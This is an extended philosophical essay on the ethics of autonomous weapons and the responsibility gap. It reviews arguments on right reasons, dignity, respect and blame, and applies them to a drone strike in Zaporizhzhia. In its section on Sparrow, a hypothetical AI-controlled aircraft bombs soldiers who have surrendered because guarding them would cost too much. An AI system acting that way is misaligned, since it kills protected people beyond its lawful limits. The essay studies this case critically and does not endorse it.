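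The first premise extends a rule about going to war. The just war tradition requires a government to have a just cause and to fight because of it, so a state that repels an invasion only as a pretext for seizing oilfields acts wrongly. Purves and colleagues apply this requirement to individual soldiers, citing Augustine, Thomas Aquinas and the American philosopher Thomas Nagel in support. They also borrow an example from Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum, in which giving Mary flowers is generous if done to cheer her up but spiteful if done to make her boyfriend jealous.

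They tested the premise on a hypothetical racist soldier. He wants to murder members of an ethnic group but knows he would not get away with it. A neighbouring country, populated mainly by that group, then invades his own. He enlists and kills scores of enemy soldiers out of hatred, but never breaks the law. Most people feel that something is wrong with what he does.

Unlike the racist, who has a bad reason for killing, a drone has none. Purves and colleagues offer a closer comparison in their sociopathic soldier, whose description Dombrovszki (2021) quotes at length in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The soldier takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he never counts the harm as a reason against an act, and he fights well because nothing troubles him. Purves and colleagues argue that anyone who objects to sending him to war should also object to sending machines.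 They add that an army may fail to screen out every sociopath, but deploying machines is more like recruiting sociopaths as a policy.

Much of the unease about the sociopath and the racist soldier comes from something other than their lack of the right reasons for killing. A real sociopath might shoot prisoners as calmly as he shoots armed enemies, and that fear is hard to set aside even when the example says he obeys the law. People may also be judging the two men's character. Someone can think the racist is a terrible man and still believe he did not wrong the soldiers he lawfully killed. A drone has no character to condemn, so the argument works only if each killing is worse because the right reason is missing, and the two examples only weakly support that claim.

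Purves and Jenkins later conceded another difficulty in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, which they wrote with Skerker. The objection "cuts both ways", because a machine can't kill for the wrong reasons either. If 70 of every 100 killings by an army came from a wish to defend the country and 30 from hatred, replacing its soldiers with drones would remove both motives. The right-reasons argument does not settle whether that is a loss, and it would seem to favour the drones if most soldiers killed out of hatred.

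Dombrovszki questions whether soldiers need the right intention. In traditional theory, he argues, the requirement applies to the leaders who take a country to war, and it may be enough for commanders to give their orders with the right intention. The officer who launched the drone presumably had a reason, such as stopping ammunition from reaching the trenches. But that was a reason to attack whoever the software found, and she never considered the sergeant himself.

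### Artillery, missiles and mines

Gunners seldom consider individuals either. They fire at a position on a map, and the shell kills whoever is there.

| Weapon | What a person chooses | What determines who dies | Whether anyone can still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | A particular man | The shooter's aim | Until the shot |
| Artillery shell | A position on a map | Who is there when it lands | Usually not after firing |
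| Cruise missile | A set of coordinates | Who is there when it arrives | Only on some models |
| Anti-personnel mine | A place to bury it | Who steps on it, perhaps years later | Only by removing or disabling it |
| Autonomous drone without a radio link | An area and a type of target | What the software recognises | No |

If the sergeant's death is wrong because nobody had a reason to kill him in particular, then most shelling is wrong too. An artillery officer's reason for attacking a trench applies to everyone in it. The drone officer's reason may be just as good, and her weapon might spare a medic whom a shell would kill.

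Purves and colleagues think a mine that could tell combatants from civilians would be better than an ordinary mine in one important respect, because it would spare civilians. But they accept that their view also implies an objection to it that doesn't apply to an ordinary mine, which is that it would choose whom to kill without having the right reasons. This is odd, because adding a sensor that stops a mine from exploding under a child takes away nobody's reasons, since the soldier who buried the mine never had a reason to kill any particular passer-by.

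A defender might reply that chance determines who dies from an ordinary mine, whereas software that picks one person out of a group does something close to deciding, without any person making the decision. This reply is more persuasive the more the software resembles a decision-maker. If the Zaporizhzhia drone was only a preprogrammed tool, as Kushnikov thought, its image recognition was a very complex trigger.

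Comparing robots with older weapons does not show that either is acceptable. Most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, largely because they keep killing civilians after wars end. Sparrow observes that the comparison may simply make people more uneasy about mines and long-range missiles.

### What the target is owed

In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and the council's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked whether letting machines decide whom to kill might be inherently wrong even if they obeyed the law and saved lives overall. He argued that legal and moral codes assume a human being makes such a decision and can deliberate before carrying it out. A machine has no morality and cannot die, so in his view it should not have the power of life and death over people.

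Heyns also applied the argument to policing. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes him as calling the use of force by unmanned systems in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity". His case is easier to make for policing than for war, because police may normally kill only to stop an immediate threat to life, whereas soldiers may attack an enemy who is walking away.

Peter Asaro compared the decision to kill with a judge's verdict and based his version of the argument on due process. Skerker and colleagues quote him as saying that due process includes a right "to make an appeal to informed human rationality and understanding". Soldiers don't hold a hearing before shooting an enemy, so the right must guarantee less in war. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) describes the right to life in armed conflict as a right not to be killed "arbitrarily, unaccountably,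 or otherwise inhumanely".

On these accounts, the drone deprives the sergeant of having a human being consider him before the attack, someone who understands what killing him means and could choose to spare him. It does not deprive him of a right to survive the war, because a rifleman could lawfully have killed him.

Soldiers sometimes spare people they may lawfully kill. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell held his fire when an enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell saw him as a fellow creature and did not feel like shooting him. A drone programmed to attack enemy soldiers would have had no reason to spare him. But the man had no right to Orwell's mercy, and an artillery crew too far away to see him could not have shown him any. If mercy matters simply because it saves lives, an army should also count the people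 who survive because a drone doesn't panic.

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016) that critics of these weapons use the word "dignity" too loosely. He ties it to a few basic conditions of a person's life, including freedom from severe pain and a minimum of liberty and self-respect. War destroys these conditions whatever weapons armies use. The victim of an explosion suffers the same injuries whether a pilot or a computer released the bomb. Living under constant threat from drones can degrade people, but drones with human pilots pose that threat too.

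Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, adds that merely asserting a threat to dignity assumes what critics have to prove. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, argues that critics need to name a feature that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that always violates human dignity. "No person considers the individual target" fails because it is also true of mines. "Software selects the target" describes autonomous weapons better, but the two sides disagree about whether it always violates dignity.

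Critics can fairly reply that other kinds of weapons may involve the same wrong. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Amanda Sharkey (2018) examined several meanings of dignity and concluded that autonomous weapons can violate it, but so can other weapons and technologies. She advised opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone.

In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer nevertheless advise campaigners to put dignity first. Arguments about distinguishing civilians from combatants imply that robots may kill combatants freely once civilians are safe, and those arguments could lose their force as technology improves. These are reasons for a campaign to use the dignity argument, but they don't show that the argument is sound.

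### Respect between enemies

People can be wronged without noticing it, which is a problem for Birnbacher's appeal to the victim's experience. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no pain, yet it is a war crime. Sparrow uses this example to explain how a quick and lawful killing might still disrespect its target.

He starts from Nagel's 1972 essay "War and Massacre", which holds that even in war, whatever one person intentionally does to another must be aimed at him as a person. A soldier can meet this demand by attacking an enemy because the enemy is fighting. A soldier who refuses to attack civilians also recognises them as people with a right to be left alone. If a robot decides whom to kill, this relationship between persons seems to be missing.

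Sparrow himself then raises the obvious objection that a robot without moral agency may be only a tool, in which case the relationship is between the officer who launches it and the people it kills. A missile officer who enters coordinates for a target 1,000 kilometres away does not know his victims either, and when someone lays a mine, it may not yet be determined whom it will kill. If those weapons allow a relationship of respect, an autonomous weapon could allow one too.

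Sparrow answers that respect depends partly on convention. Societies have different ideas about how to treat a corpse, but once a shared understanding exists, violating it on purpose expresses contempt. He cites a public opinion survey that found strong hostility to robots killing people, and he takes this to mean that most people regard such a killing as treating a human being like vermin. On this view, the officer who sends the drone does have a relationship with the sergeant, a disrespectful one. The officer denies him the respect that enemies owe each other as human beings, which is a loss to him even if a rifleman would have killed him a minute later.

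This version can distinguish drones from missiles, because the public may condemn one and tolerate the other. But it also makes the wrong depend on public opinion, which changes. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans became more willing to accept autonomous weapons when told that the weapons would protect American troops. Sparrow admits that convention is a much weaker basis than critics might like, but he thinks it is enough to support a treaty. He notes that chemical weapons were also controversial before states came to treat them as evil in themselves.

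Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow*, call Sparrow's distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. They add that using robots for an attack is compatible with respect if soldiers could permissibly carry it out and the robots would kill fewer civilians. This argument is convincing for the civilians, but it does little for the sergeant unless the drone would also be better at noticing that he had surrendered. In a later essay, *Robots and Respect Revisited*, Sparrow moves from autonomous weapons to autonomous military operations. If software also chose the area and time of an attack, an officer's reasons would explain less of the decision.

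Skerker and colleagues offer a replacement for both the right-reasons argument and Sparrow's. It treats soldiers as parties to an unspoken contract:

1. By enlisting, soldiers on each side give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war.
2. They give up this right only to beings that can have duties and understand why moral rules matter.
3. A machine has no projects of its own and no sense of its own mortality, so it cannot understand what a life is worth to the person living it.
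4. An officer cannot pass her permission to kill on to a machine, just as an accountant who may read a client's papers may not send them to another firm.
5. An officer who sends a machine to kill an enemy soldier therefore violates his rights.

Their contract avoids the problem of hateful soldiers because it requires only that soldiers be able to act for moral reasons, not that they do so. A submarine officer who launches a missile has this ability. On this account, the sergeant loses his right not to be a machine's target, though he never gave it up.

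But no soldier negotiates such a contract, so its terms depend on what soldiers would have reason to accept. The sergeant might well accept drones if a faultless one were less likely than a frightened rifleman to kill him after he surrendered. Skerker and colleagues also agree that an unsophisticated weapon is only a means by which a person kills, so their argument probably does not cover the drones used in Zaporizhzhia. It applies only to a machine advanced enough to select targets in its own right but still unable to bear duties. They think a machine could meet both conditions if it made very few empirical mistakes but lacked moral understanding, though a sceptic could answer that accuracy does not stop a machine from being a tool.

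### Whether the victim would rather survive

Most people under attack would care more about surviving than about the attacker's reasons. If soldiers clearing a village would kill six civilians and drones would kill two, insisting on human judgment would mean four more civilian deaths. Purves and colleagues could accept the drones in that case. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that there are strong moral reasons to keep developing such weapons, even leaving military advantage aside.

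The manner of death matters to victims too. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* describes soldiers in past wars who died slowly from wounds caused by imprecise weapons, and suggests that weapons that kill instantly might offend dignity less. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* asks whether "dehumanizing" war is really bad if it reduces cruelty and pain.

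Sparrow is suspicious of appeals to what victims prefer. He discusses Brian Williams' claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred strikes by American drones, which had human pilots, to operations by the Pakistani army, because the army did far more damage. A civilian who chooses the less dangerous of two attackers hasn't agreed to be attacked by either. Sparrow compares offering civilians this kind of choice to making a threat: accept the risk from our robots, or we will send our soldiers.

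He is right that the choice is not consent, but it is still evidence of what people think is at stake for them. An innocent defendant might choose a computer that wrongly convicts 2% of innocent people over a jury that wrongly convicts 5%, and refusing the computer for the sake of his dignity would be strange. If people likely to be attacked would give up human deliberation for a modest gain in safety, attacking them without it wrongs them less than Heyns supposed.

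### Whether the same arguments condemn driverless cars

Careful driving takes judgment, so the claim that machines cannot exercise judgment counts against driverless cars as well as autonomous weapons. But Waymo's low crash rate suggests that software can avoid many crashes without moral understanding. Purves and colleagues expected driverless cars to be safer because they would make fewer empirical and practical mistakes. Drivers who miss a red light, for example, rarely do so because of mistaken moral beliefs.

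The right-reasons argument is harder to confine to war. When a driverless car is about to crash, its software may choose a path that kills somebody, though it has no reasons in the philosopher's sense. Dombrovszki reports two answers from Purves and colleagues. First, people build cars for peaceful purposes such as transport and safety, and lethal decisions are not part of a car's normal operation. Second, a car rarely makes such decisions, while a weapon makes them continually.

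Dombrovszki makes two objections to the answer about frequency. He argues that only accidental killings of civilians should count, because combatants are legitimate targets, and that Purves and colleagues never say how many lethal decisions are too many. The first objection begs the question, because they hold that even a lawful killing needs the right reasons. The second is fair, because a country has many fatal crashes even though any one car is rarely in one. If driverless cars covered the more than three trillion miles that Americans drive each year, at a fifth of the human death rate that RAND used, they would still be involved in roughly 7,000 deaths a year. However, very few of those crashes would involve a choice between victims.

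The answer about purpose relies on a familiar moral distinction between aiming at a death and knowingly risking one. An attack on the sergeant succeeds only if it kills or disables him, whereas a taxi journey that kills a pedestrian has failed, even if the company expected a few such deaths each year. Dombrovszki replies that an army fighting a just war also has a good purpose, such as protecting civilians or bringing peace sooner. But the distinction still holds, because the army pursues that purpose by killing people and the taxi company does not.

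The distinction between a weapon that aims at death and a car that only risks it creates a problem for Purves and colleagues. A machine without beliefs or desires cannot aim at anything, so they have to base the distinction on what designers and users intend. But if human intentions can show that a car's purpose is innocent, an officer's intentions might also supply the reasons for a drone attack. Purves and colleagues could answer that her general purpose is too remote from the choice of the sergeant as a target. They would then need to explain why an artillery officer's purpose is close enough to the people his shells kill.

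The distinction also separates victims of the same weapon. If the Zaporizhzhia drone was aiming at propane tanks, nobody chose Tetiana Bubynets or the two men who died with her as targets. In that case, their deaths resulted from a risk the attackers took with other people's lives, and in that respect were more like road deaths than like the sergeant's.

Purves and colleagues would extend their argument to cars if the distinction fails. They want a high bar for any artificial intelligence that could make life-and-death decisions, and think it plausible that no autonomous system could meet it. But they already allow other considerations to outweigh a machine's lack of reasons, so a driverless fleet that prevented most serious crashes would have a strong case for being allowed on the road. An army would have to show that its drones saved lives on a comparable scale.

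## Whether anyone is to blame when the machine chose the target

A drone cannot give reasons for a killing, so the relatives of the dead will want an answer from the people behind it. With most weapons, they know whom to blame. The manufacturer is at fault if a shell lands short because of a faulty fuse, and an officer is at fault if he orders a working shell fired at a hospital. There would be a responsibility gap if a weapon worked as designed and the officer followed the manual, but it still killed people it should have spared.

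### How makers lose control of a learning machine

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He started from the control condition for blame and argued that programmers lose this control by degrees:

1. Programmers can read and correct the rules of traditional software, but they can only test what a neural network has learned.
2. A machine that learns by trial and error keeps changing after delivery, and some errors are an unavoidable part of its learning.
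3. A robot that also moves about by itself may do this learning where its makers cannot watch or correct it.

By the last stage, the machine's surroundings shape its behaviour more than its programmers do. Lode Lauwaert and Ann-Katrien Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, mention AIBO, a robot dog that Sony launched in 1999, which adapted its programmed walk to the shape of its owner's house. The new walk could send the dog into a toddler at the top of the stairs, even though Sony did not design that walk and the owner did not choose it. Matthias thought giving up such machines was unrealistic, and believed that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close the gap the machines create.

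His argument applies best to machines that keep learning while in use. If engineers freeze a network before delivery, it should always respond to the same image in the same way, so earlier tests give some evidence of how it will behave. Surprises then come mostly from scenes the tests left out. Someone is often to blame for not knowing how the machine would handle those scenes, as the testing before the Joo Koon train collision suggests.

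A responsibility gap is also different from an unsolved case. Lauwaert and Oimann give the example of stepping in chewing gum dropped by someone who is long gone but still to blame. Investigators may never learn who launched the drones at Zaporizhzhia, but that would not mean nobody was at fault.

### Robert Sparrow's three candidates

Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), several years before his essays on surrender and respect. He imagined an aircraft under the control of artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asked who should face it here. His argument has six steps:

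1. Fighting a war is permissible only if somebody can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmer cannot justly answer for what an autonomous weapon does.
3. Nor can the commander who sends it into battle.
4. Nor can the machine.
5. There is no other candidate.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon in war.

Sparrow based the first step on respect for the enemy. An army that kills people without anyone having to answer for it treats their deaths as though they hardly mattered.

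Sparrow gave two reasons not to blame the programmer. First, a programmer who warns the army that the weapon may attack the wrong targets passes responsibility for that risk to whoever decides to use it. Second, an autonomous machine will do things its programmer neither intended nor predicted, and Sparrow compared blaming the programmer for these to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

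Armies would prefer to blame the commander, as they do when an artillery officer's shells go astray. Sparrow thought this fair for simple weapons. But the more autonomous a weapon is, the less the commander's orders determine what it does, and beyond some point he would be blamed for decisions he could not control. Sparrow thought the machine itself could be blamed only if it could suffer punishment.

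Sparrow used a comparison to child soldiers to answer the possible objection that these excuses cannot all hold, because a weapon is either a tool whose user is to blame or an agent that is itself to blame. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes decisions that his commander cannot fully control, yet he does not understand enough to deserve blame for them. Sparrow counted this gap in responsibility among the many reasons why using child soldiers is wrong. Robots might likewise have too much autonomy for the commander to answer for their acts, but too little to answer for themselves.

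The comparison may help Sparrow's opponents more than it helps him. Most people could easily name someone to blame if the boy shot civilians. Lauwaert and Oimann use a similar case to argue that the officer who armed him is responsible. Sparrow could reply that the officer is to blame for arming a child, which is a different wrong from killing the civilians. Suppose two officers each arm a boy, and only one of the boys ever kills anyone. Some people think the officers are equally guilty, because only luck separates them. Others think only that boy's officer has deaths to answer for. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck, and it arises with any risky act, whether or not a machine is involved.

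### Whether every death needs somebody to blame

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller disputed the first step by drawing on how engineers think about failure. No bridge can withstand every storm, so engineers build each one to a tolerance, a stated level of reliability under stated conditions. If a bridge meets a sensible standard and an extraordinary storm brings it down, nobody is necessarily at fault.

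Simpson and Müller proposed treating weapons in the same way. The makers are to blame if a drone fails more often than its tolerance allows, officers are to blame if they use it in conditions it was not built for, and those who set the tolerance are to blame if it was too lax. If all of them have done their jobs, a civilian may still die and no one will be to blame. Simpson and Müller thought this acceptable as long as using the weapon distributes risk fairly, which broadly means that it doesn't protect soldiers by exposing civilians to more danger than human soldiers would.

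Suppose the tolerance is one wrongful attack in 1,000, and an army launches 5,000 drones. It should expect about five wrongful attacks even if everyone does their job. Forty would show that something was wrong with the drones or with how officers used them. But no family could tell from the total whether the attack on their relative was one of the unavoidable five.

This is a good reply to Sparrow's first step. War already involves blameless deaths, as when a gunner takes every precaution and an unexpected gust carries the shell into a house, and few people think this makes artillery wrong. The proposal is harder to apply to Sparrow's aircraft, because bombing soldiers who have surrendered is a different kind of failure from missing a target, and a single error rate would count the two together. Without published failure rates, outsiders also cannot check whether a tolerance exists, let alone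 whether it is fair.

Lauwaert and Oimann add that even if a gap existed, it would not necessarily be a disaster. If blame is meant to prevent a repetition, an engineer may achieve that by correcting the software, without anyone being punished. If blame is meant to affirm the victim's worth, a funeral does that too. Their point about prevention is sound. Their point about funerals is weaker, because a funeral honours someone who died of a stroke as much as someone killed by a careless officer. The relatives of someone killed through carelessness usually also want somebody to acknowledge the wrong.

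### Whether the programmer and the commander are excused

Sparrow's excuse for the programmer depends on the buyer having been warned about the weapon's limits. A developer who gives an army an accuracy figure has given a warning of sorts, but the army might not work out how many civilians the software would flag as targets in a mostly civilian town. Developers also decide how certain the software must be before it attacks and what it does when it is unsure, which gives them more direct control than parents have over how a child acts after leaving home.

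More of the debate concerns the commander. Johannes Himmelreich argued in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that she can control an outcome without steering the weapon. On his account, she has control, roughly, if the outcome depends reliably on which order she gives. Generals have this kind of control over soldiers whose movements they never see.

The commander at Zaporizhzhia could certainly have prevented the three deaths by keeping the drones on the ground. But launching them did not reliably lead to those deaths, so the commander had much less control over whether they happened after launch. Being able to prevent a harm is not enough for blame. If it were, a shop would be to blame for every stabbing with a knife it had sold.

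Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, argues that the commander exercises control by deciding to switch the machine on. He imagines a car factory that runs by itself once a person presses a button. Normally it builds the car in the blueprint. One day a part is missing, and instead of stopping, the robots make a substitute out of other parts and produce a car nobody designed. Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything, because they were carrying out a program that allowed for such changes. The factory also cannot refuse to start, whereas a person who hears an alarm clock can stay in bed.

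Sparrow's commander could likewise choose whether to activate the weapon, and could foresee that it might make mistakes. Calderonio thinks the comparison with parents may suit programmers but not users, because someone must start the weapon for every operation, whereas grown-up children act on their own.

He claims only to narrow the gap, "even if not entirely close it", and his factory example shows why. He accepts that it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button fully to blame for the altered car, which they could neither foresee nor control. Pressing the button determines whether anything happens, but gives the person much less control over what happens. A hiker who drops a lit match in a dry forest can't control the fire either, but she is to blame because she knew, or should have known, that the forest could burn.

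Lauwaert and Oimann argue that responsibility requires a person to have helped cause the outcome, been able to weigh the options and decide, and had the relevant knowledge. Matthias and Sparrow also require the person to keep control after the process begins. Lauwaert and Oimann reject this requirement, using the example of a driver who knows he has epilepsy, drives anyway, has a seizure and badly injures a cyclist. He controls nothing during the seizure, but he is still responsible because he knew of the risk and chose to take it.

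They argue that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon is in a similar position. She cannot know when or where it will go wrong, but she knows the kinds of harm it can cause, such as killing civilians or destroying their homes. If she doesn't know, she should, because finding out is part of her job.

The example refutes the claim that a person must keep control until the end to be responsible, but it does not show that everyone who takes a known risk deserves blame. An artillery officer knows that some shells go astray, and may still be right to fire. The epileptic driver seems blameworthy because the risk was serious and he had no good reason to impose it on others. If he had been free of seizures for ten years and had his doctor's permission to drive, most people would judge him differently. Lauwaert and Oimann can accept this, since by "responsible" they mean only that someone is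 a fair candidate for praise or blame. They also concede that a gap in responsibility may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

### Blame that several people share

Sparrow considered the candidates for blame one at a time, but many disasters involve several people, none of whom did enough to cause the outcome alone. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, a crewman had slept while the doors stood open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's designers had fitted no light to alert the captain. Lauwaert and Oimann call this a problem of many hands. It can be very hard to say how much each person is to blame, but that doesn't mean nobody is.

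Seumas Miller's *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025) treats collective responsibility as joint responsibility, which belongs to the individuals who act together rather than to a separate collective entity. Miller's example is a drone strike on a man who is burying a bomb. A soldier on the ground reports him, analysts confirm from close-up images what he is doing, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. None of them killed the man alone, but all are jointly responsible for his death. Each also has duties specific to their role. The analyst, for instance, must give an honest judgment even if the commander would like a different one.

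An autonomous weapon removes some human roles during a mission, but people have filled others beforehand. Miller distinguishes between selecting targets before a mission and during it. People still select targets beforehand, for example by programming a drone to attack all enemy combatants in an area, even if software selects them during the mission. Politicians and commanders are morally responsible for the harm if they used the weapon when they knew, or should have known, that it was unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

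In a journal article, Miller (2025) connects this to the precautionary principle, which calls for particular care with technology whose dangers people do not yet understand. Commanders who ignore the principle can't use surprise at the outcome as an excuse. Miller nevertheless wants a ban on weapons that leave people out of the loop, so someone can reject the responsibility gap and still oppose these weapons.

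Joint responsibility fills the gap in Sparrow's fifth step, but it needs limits. The members of Miller's drone crew share a purpose and know what the others are doing. Nvidia has no such connection with a Russian unit that puts one of the company's minicomputers in a drone. Even when people share the purpose of destroying a target, killing a civilian may not be part of that purpose. Their joint blame for a civilian's death then depends on how much each of them knew about the danger to civilians, which also decides individual blame.

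### Accepting blame in advance

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard accept that nobody can predict everything an autonomous weapon will do, and conclude that it would be unfair to impose blame for actions nobody foresaw. In 2022 they proposed that people should accept this blame voluntarily. Before designing or using the weapon, a person would study its limits and agree to answer personally for whatever it does, including anything unforeseen. Taddeo and Blanchard call this a "moral gambit" because the person hopes that nothing will go wrong but promises to take the blame if it does.

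To make the gambit an informed one, military institutions would have to buy systems whose workings people can interpret, train those who decide on their use, keep records, investigate mistakes and provide redress. The duty could not come automatically with a promotion. Taddeo and Blanchard also limit the proposal to non-lethal weapons, since a person's right to gamble with her own moral record does not extend to other people's lives.

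That limit is weaker than it looks, because Taddeo and Blanchard classify a weapon by its purpose, so one meant only to destroy equipment counts as non-lethal. The Zaporizhzhia drone killed three people, but it might still count as non-lethal if it was aiming at propane tanks. However, they also require users to reduce the risk of accidental deaths as far as possible, and flying past inhabited buildings would probably not meet that requirement.

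It is also doubtful that a promise can create blame. A father who promises to pay for any window his daughter breaks owes the money if she breaks one, but his promise does not make him guilty of breaking it. If the officer was careless, she is to blame whether or not she promised anything. If she took every reasonable care, her promise gives the victims someone who will face them, apologise and make amends, which is valuable but closer to accepting a debt than to being guilty.

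Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, objects that armies would probably not enforce officers' promises to accept blame in advance. On August 29, 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi, seven children and two other adults. The Pentagon admitted that the strike was a tragic mistake. An investigation found no violation of law, two senior commanders recommended punishing nobody, and the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, agreed. Chomanski also cites a 2014 Amnesty International report, which found that the American military largely polices itself, since commanders decide which cases go to trial and may have their own conduct to hide. An officer who expects to escape punishment risks little by accepting blame in advance, and may use the weapons too freely.

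Strict enforcement could instead lead an officer to leave an autonomous weapon unused even when it would save lives. Chomanski compares the officer with officials at the US Food and Drug Administration, who face blame for approving a dangerous drug but seldom for delaying a useful one. In the early 1980s, a team there was ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, when reviews took more than two and a half years on average. A supervisor agreed that the drug was safe but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

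His two objections apply to different armies, or to the same army at different times, so both can hold. In the Kabul case, people were controlling the drone and the chain of command was known, yet nobody was punished for the deaths of ten civilians. For the victims' families, an army's unwillingness to punish its own members may matter more than any gap in responsibility that autonomy creates.

### A gap in deserved punishment

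John Danaher argued in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that a robot need not frustrate every purpose of accountability. A company can compensate the injured even if it was not at fault, and engineers can prevent a repetition. But after a serious wrong, many people also want a wrongdoer to suffer in proportion to it, and many philosophers and lawyers think they are right. Such punishment is just only if the person punished deserves it.

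Danaher argued that as robots cause more deaths, people will still look for someone to punish, but the robots will be unsuitable for punishment and the people behind them will often have done too little wrong to deserve it. He called this mismatch a retribution gap. He feared that it would lead people to pick scapegoats or lose confidence in the law. It might also give opponents of retribution a chance to argue for other responses to harm.

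Danaher's gap can remain even when somebody is plainly at fault. Suppose a commander carelessly launches a drone that kills a family. She deserves punishment for carelessness, which is usually much lighter than the punishment for murder. The relatives may feel that a massacre has taken place and that nobody has been punished for a massacre. Families of people killed by careless drivers often feel the same way.

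Whether this is a moral problem depends on what punishment is for. On Schlick and Smart's view of blame as a way of changing behaviour, blame has no further purpose once the army has corrected its practices. Even a retributivist, who believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, need not think that every death is someone's fault. People's wish to punish is therefore poor evidence that someone has escaped what he deserved, though it is good evidence of a social problem.

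### A theorem about responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim a mathematical proof that no scheme can properly assign responsibility for some of the things people and AI systems do together. The result depends heavily on its assumptions, which begin with how the group works:

- The people and AI systems influence one another, and at least one loop contains both. A program might recommend a target, for example, and then adjust to the officer's response.
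- Each AI system acts partly as its human supervisors would and partly on a policy of its own.
- The influences running round the loop settle into a single stable pattern.
- A member of the group can foresee an outcome to some degree if, and only if, its actions affect that outcome.

Tibebu and Shemtaga then set four conditions for dividing responsibility among the members, including the AI systems. Only members who helped cause the outcome may receive a share. No member's share may exceed the probability with which that member could foresee the outcome. At least one share must be more than trivial, and all the shares must add up to 100%.

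They measure each AI system's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1. The figure combines how far it departs from what its supervisors would approve with how far its beliefs are independent of theirs. Let Λ be the lowest figure in the loop and *n* the number of members. According to the proof, some outcomes depend only on members of the loop, and none of them can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. Their shares can therefore add up to no more than *n*(1 − Λ), which falls short of 100% whenever

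Λ > 1 − 1/*n*.

For an officer and two programs, *n* is 3 and the threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each of the three can bear at most 30% of the blame. Together they can bear at most 90%, which leaves at least 10% that can't be assigned to any of them. Audits would not help unless they also made the programs less autonomous.

The condition about foresight is hard to accept. Suppose a man loads one chamber of a six-shot revolver, spins it, points it at a stranger and fires. He can foresee her death with a probability of one in six, so under the rule his share of the blame could not exceed about 17%, and there is nobody else to blame for the rest. Yet he is fully to blame if she dies. The rule produces a responsibility gap even when no machine is involved, because it leaves out recklessness.

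The assumption that shares of blame must add up to 100% is also doubtful. If two people push a man off a bridge, each may be fully to blame for his death, and a third accomplice would not reduce the guilt of the first two. Tibebu and Shemtaga note that courts can already hold several defendants liable together for one harm, and that their own impossibility result no longer holds if only the group as a whole must have caused the outcome.

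The limit on foresight is also open to question. The main text of the proof treats how little the members know about a program's internal state as a limit on how confidently they can predict the outcome. But an officer who knows nothing about a drone's software can confidently expect a crash if nine out of ten such drones have crashed before.

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated artificial systems. They acknowledge that this checks the model's consistency, not its fit with real organisations. The theorem also doesn't cover arrangements in which influence runs only one way. If the Zaporizhzhia drones had no contact with their operators after launch, there was no loop during the flight, and the theorem would probably not apply to them, however autonomous they were.

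### Who is to blame for Zaporizhzhia

The known facts fit Sparrow's argument badly. He excused the commander because the machine's own choice put the outcome beyond her control. But the three victims at Zaporizhzhia died because the drone hit an apartment building on its way to the target. A drone flying low through a city may hit a building whether software or a pilot chose its target.

At least four groups of people made decisions that contributed to the deaths. Some of them may have been the same people.

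| Who | What they decided | What they could foresee | When they deserve blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who chose the area | To attack a petrol station near people's homes | That civilians would be close to the target and the flight path | If they had no good military reason, or ignored the homes |
| Those who trained the classifier | Which objects the software would recognise | That a civilian fuel tank can look like a military one | If they hid or failed to look for dangerous errors |
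| Those who approved the system | That the drone was ready for use over a city | How often it had missed or crashed in earlier flights | If they approved it without adequate tests |
| Those who ordered the attack | When to launch, and how many drones | Whatever the others had told them or they should have asked | If they took an unjustified risk with civilians' lives |

A person is reckless if they know of a serious and unjustified risk and take it anyway. Suppose an officer sends six drones, each with a 5% chance of hitting an inhabited building. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one hits such a building is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. An officer who knew this and ordered the attack for a small military gain would be reckless, even though she could not have predicted which drone would fail or which building it would hit. If she never asked about the failure rate, she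 would be negligent, because a careful officer would have asked.

Suppose a sensor with an undetectable flaw made the drone fly too low. The people who built and approved the sensor might be blameless, but the officer could not use the flaw as an excuse. She could know that an experimental drone might fail without knowing how, so the launch was equally reckless whether or not the sensor failed.

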